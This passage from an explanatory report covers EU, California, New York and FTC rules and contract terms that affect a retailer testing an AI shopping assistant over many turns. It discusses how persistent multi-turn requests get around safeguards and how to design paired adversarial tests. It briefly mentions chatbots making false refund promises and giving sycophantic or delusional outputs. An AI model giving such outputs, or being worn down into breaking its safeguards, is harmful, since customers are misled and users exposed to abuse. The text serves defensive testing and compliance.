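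A system launched before 2 December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk rules unless its design changes significantly after that date. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their systems have not changed. A company that replaces its model every few months could lose this exemption quickly if regulators treat a new model as a significant change in design.

The new prohibitions in Article 5 apply regardless of a system's risk class and come closer than the high-risk rules to requiring tests under pressure. A provider may not offer a system if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The Omnibus's explanatory text says safeguards should take account of foreseeable circumvention, and its list of possible measures includes refusal training, filters and abuse detection. It also mentions virtual try-on tools as a legitimate use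 when intimate parts are not exposed or the person has consented. If the clothing retailer adds such a tool, it should test what happens when a user keeps asking for less clothing. The law doesn't explicitly require a multi-turn test, but without one a company would struggle to show that its safeguards resist circumvention.

### US rules on companion chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. As enacted, it requires operators to have a published protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Operators must also report to the state annually from July 2027. People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses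 or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The law does not require multi-turn tests, although it was written for long relationships between users and chatbots. It also excludes bots used only for customer service, so the retailer's assistant is exempt as long as it does only that. A "style companion" that remembers details of customers' lives and chats with them every evening might not be exempt. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, has a similar exclusion. It requires a way to detect suicidal thoughts and regular reminders that the user is not talking to a human, but it does not require multi-turn tests.

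The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency, has asked companies about testing without setting a standard for it. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they measure, test and monitor their companion chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. The orders are part of a study and do not require the companies to run multi-turn tests.

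An earlier FTC case is more relevant to a retailer. The agency alleged that DoNotPay had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its output matched a human lawyer's work. DoNotPay settled for $193,000 and agreed not to make such claims without evidence. The case suggests that a retailer should not advertise an assistant that "always gets our refund policy right" if it has tested only first replies, although the case did not set a requirement for multi-turn testing.

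In December 2025, a group of state attorneys general went further, writing to leading AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs and calling for safety tests before release. The letter did not create a legal duty. It also does not appear to have prescribed multi-turn tests, although single prompts would be a poor way to check for such outputs.

### What providers' terms leave to the deployer

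If the retailer has to pay a customer, it may want to recover the money from the model's provider, but standard terms make that difficult. Anthropic's mid-2025 commercial terms made the business customer responsible for judging whether outputs suited its purpose, and required it to tell its users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. The retailer could follow that instruction and still lose a case like *Moffatt*, where the tribunal saw no reason for customers to double-check one part of a website against another. Anthropic also promised to defend customers against intellectual property claims, but that promise would not cover a mistaken refund.

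Providers revise these documents, so the retailer has to read the version it is signing and any usage policies that version incorporates. If it buys a finished assistant from a software vendor, it also has to read the vendor's contract.

Permission to test can be unclear. OpenAI's December 2024 consumer terms forbade users to bypass its safety measures. A test in which a simulated customer demands a late refund seems unlikely to breach such a clause, because it tests the retailer's own rule. But if an audit checks for unsafe advice about spyware or self-harm, the provider's abuse detectors may flag it as a real attack. If the provider then suspended the retailer's account, the live assistant could stop working too. The retailer should get the provider's written permission for such audits and run them from a separate account.

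How much notice a deployer gets of a change depends on which component is changing. In 2025, Anthropic promised in its documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. That would be enough time for a three-week audit, a repair and a second audit. A contract that requires notice of "model changes" may not cover filter updates, which Amazon applies automatically.

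The retailer's access to logs depends on who hosts the assistant. If a vendor runs the whole service, the retailer may see only a dashboard of chats, without the system prompt or filter decisions. The retailer needs a contractual right to the full records, and that right must continue after the contract ends because a customer may complain months later.

### Terms a buyer could ask for

A small retailer is unlikely to renegotiate a large provider's standard terms. It may get better terms from a vendor that builds assistants for shops, and it can at least use the answers to choose between vendors.

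| Subject | What the contract could require |
|---|---|
| Test results | Paired single-turn and multi-turn results for the configuration on sale, repeated after each major change |
| Permission to test | Written consent to adversarial tests, including repeated attempts, with a contact who can restore a suspended account |
| Changes | At least six weeks' notice of changes to the model, filters, default settings or vendor-added instructions, and the right to keep the old version during that time |
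| Logs | Full conversations with configuration versions and filter decisions, in a format the retailer can export |
| Incidents | A named contact, a deadline for replying, and help in reproducing a confirmed failure |
| Remedies | A free repair or the right to leave without penalty if the assistant fails an agreed test |

Urgent security fixes should be exempt from the notice period, as long as the vendor tells the retailer about them the same day.

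Paired results are useful only if the two tests match, which Cisco's did not. The retailer could ask the vendor to try each of 200 forbidden requests in ten fresh chats with one reply each, then in one chat with ten replies. The vendor would use the same judge for both methods and report how many requests succeeded at least once under each. If 20 succeed in fresh chats and 50 in long ones, retrying alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The vendor should also hand over the transcripts so that the retailer can check the judge's labels.

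The remedy needs a number that both sides can test. Suppose the contract sets a target of improper promises in no more than 1% of conversations, and the test covers 300 conversations. An assistant with a failure rate of exactly 1% would fail more than three times in about a third of such tests, so a limit of three would penalize many vendors that had met the target. With a limit of five, that assistant would fail the test about 8% of the time, while one with a 3% failure rate would pass about 11% of the time. These figures assume 300 different scenarios, not repeated runs of a few.

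The parties should also agree on who writes the scenarios. The retailer should keep some of them secret until the day of the test, just as it should keep some secret in its own audit.
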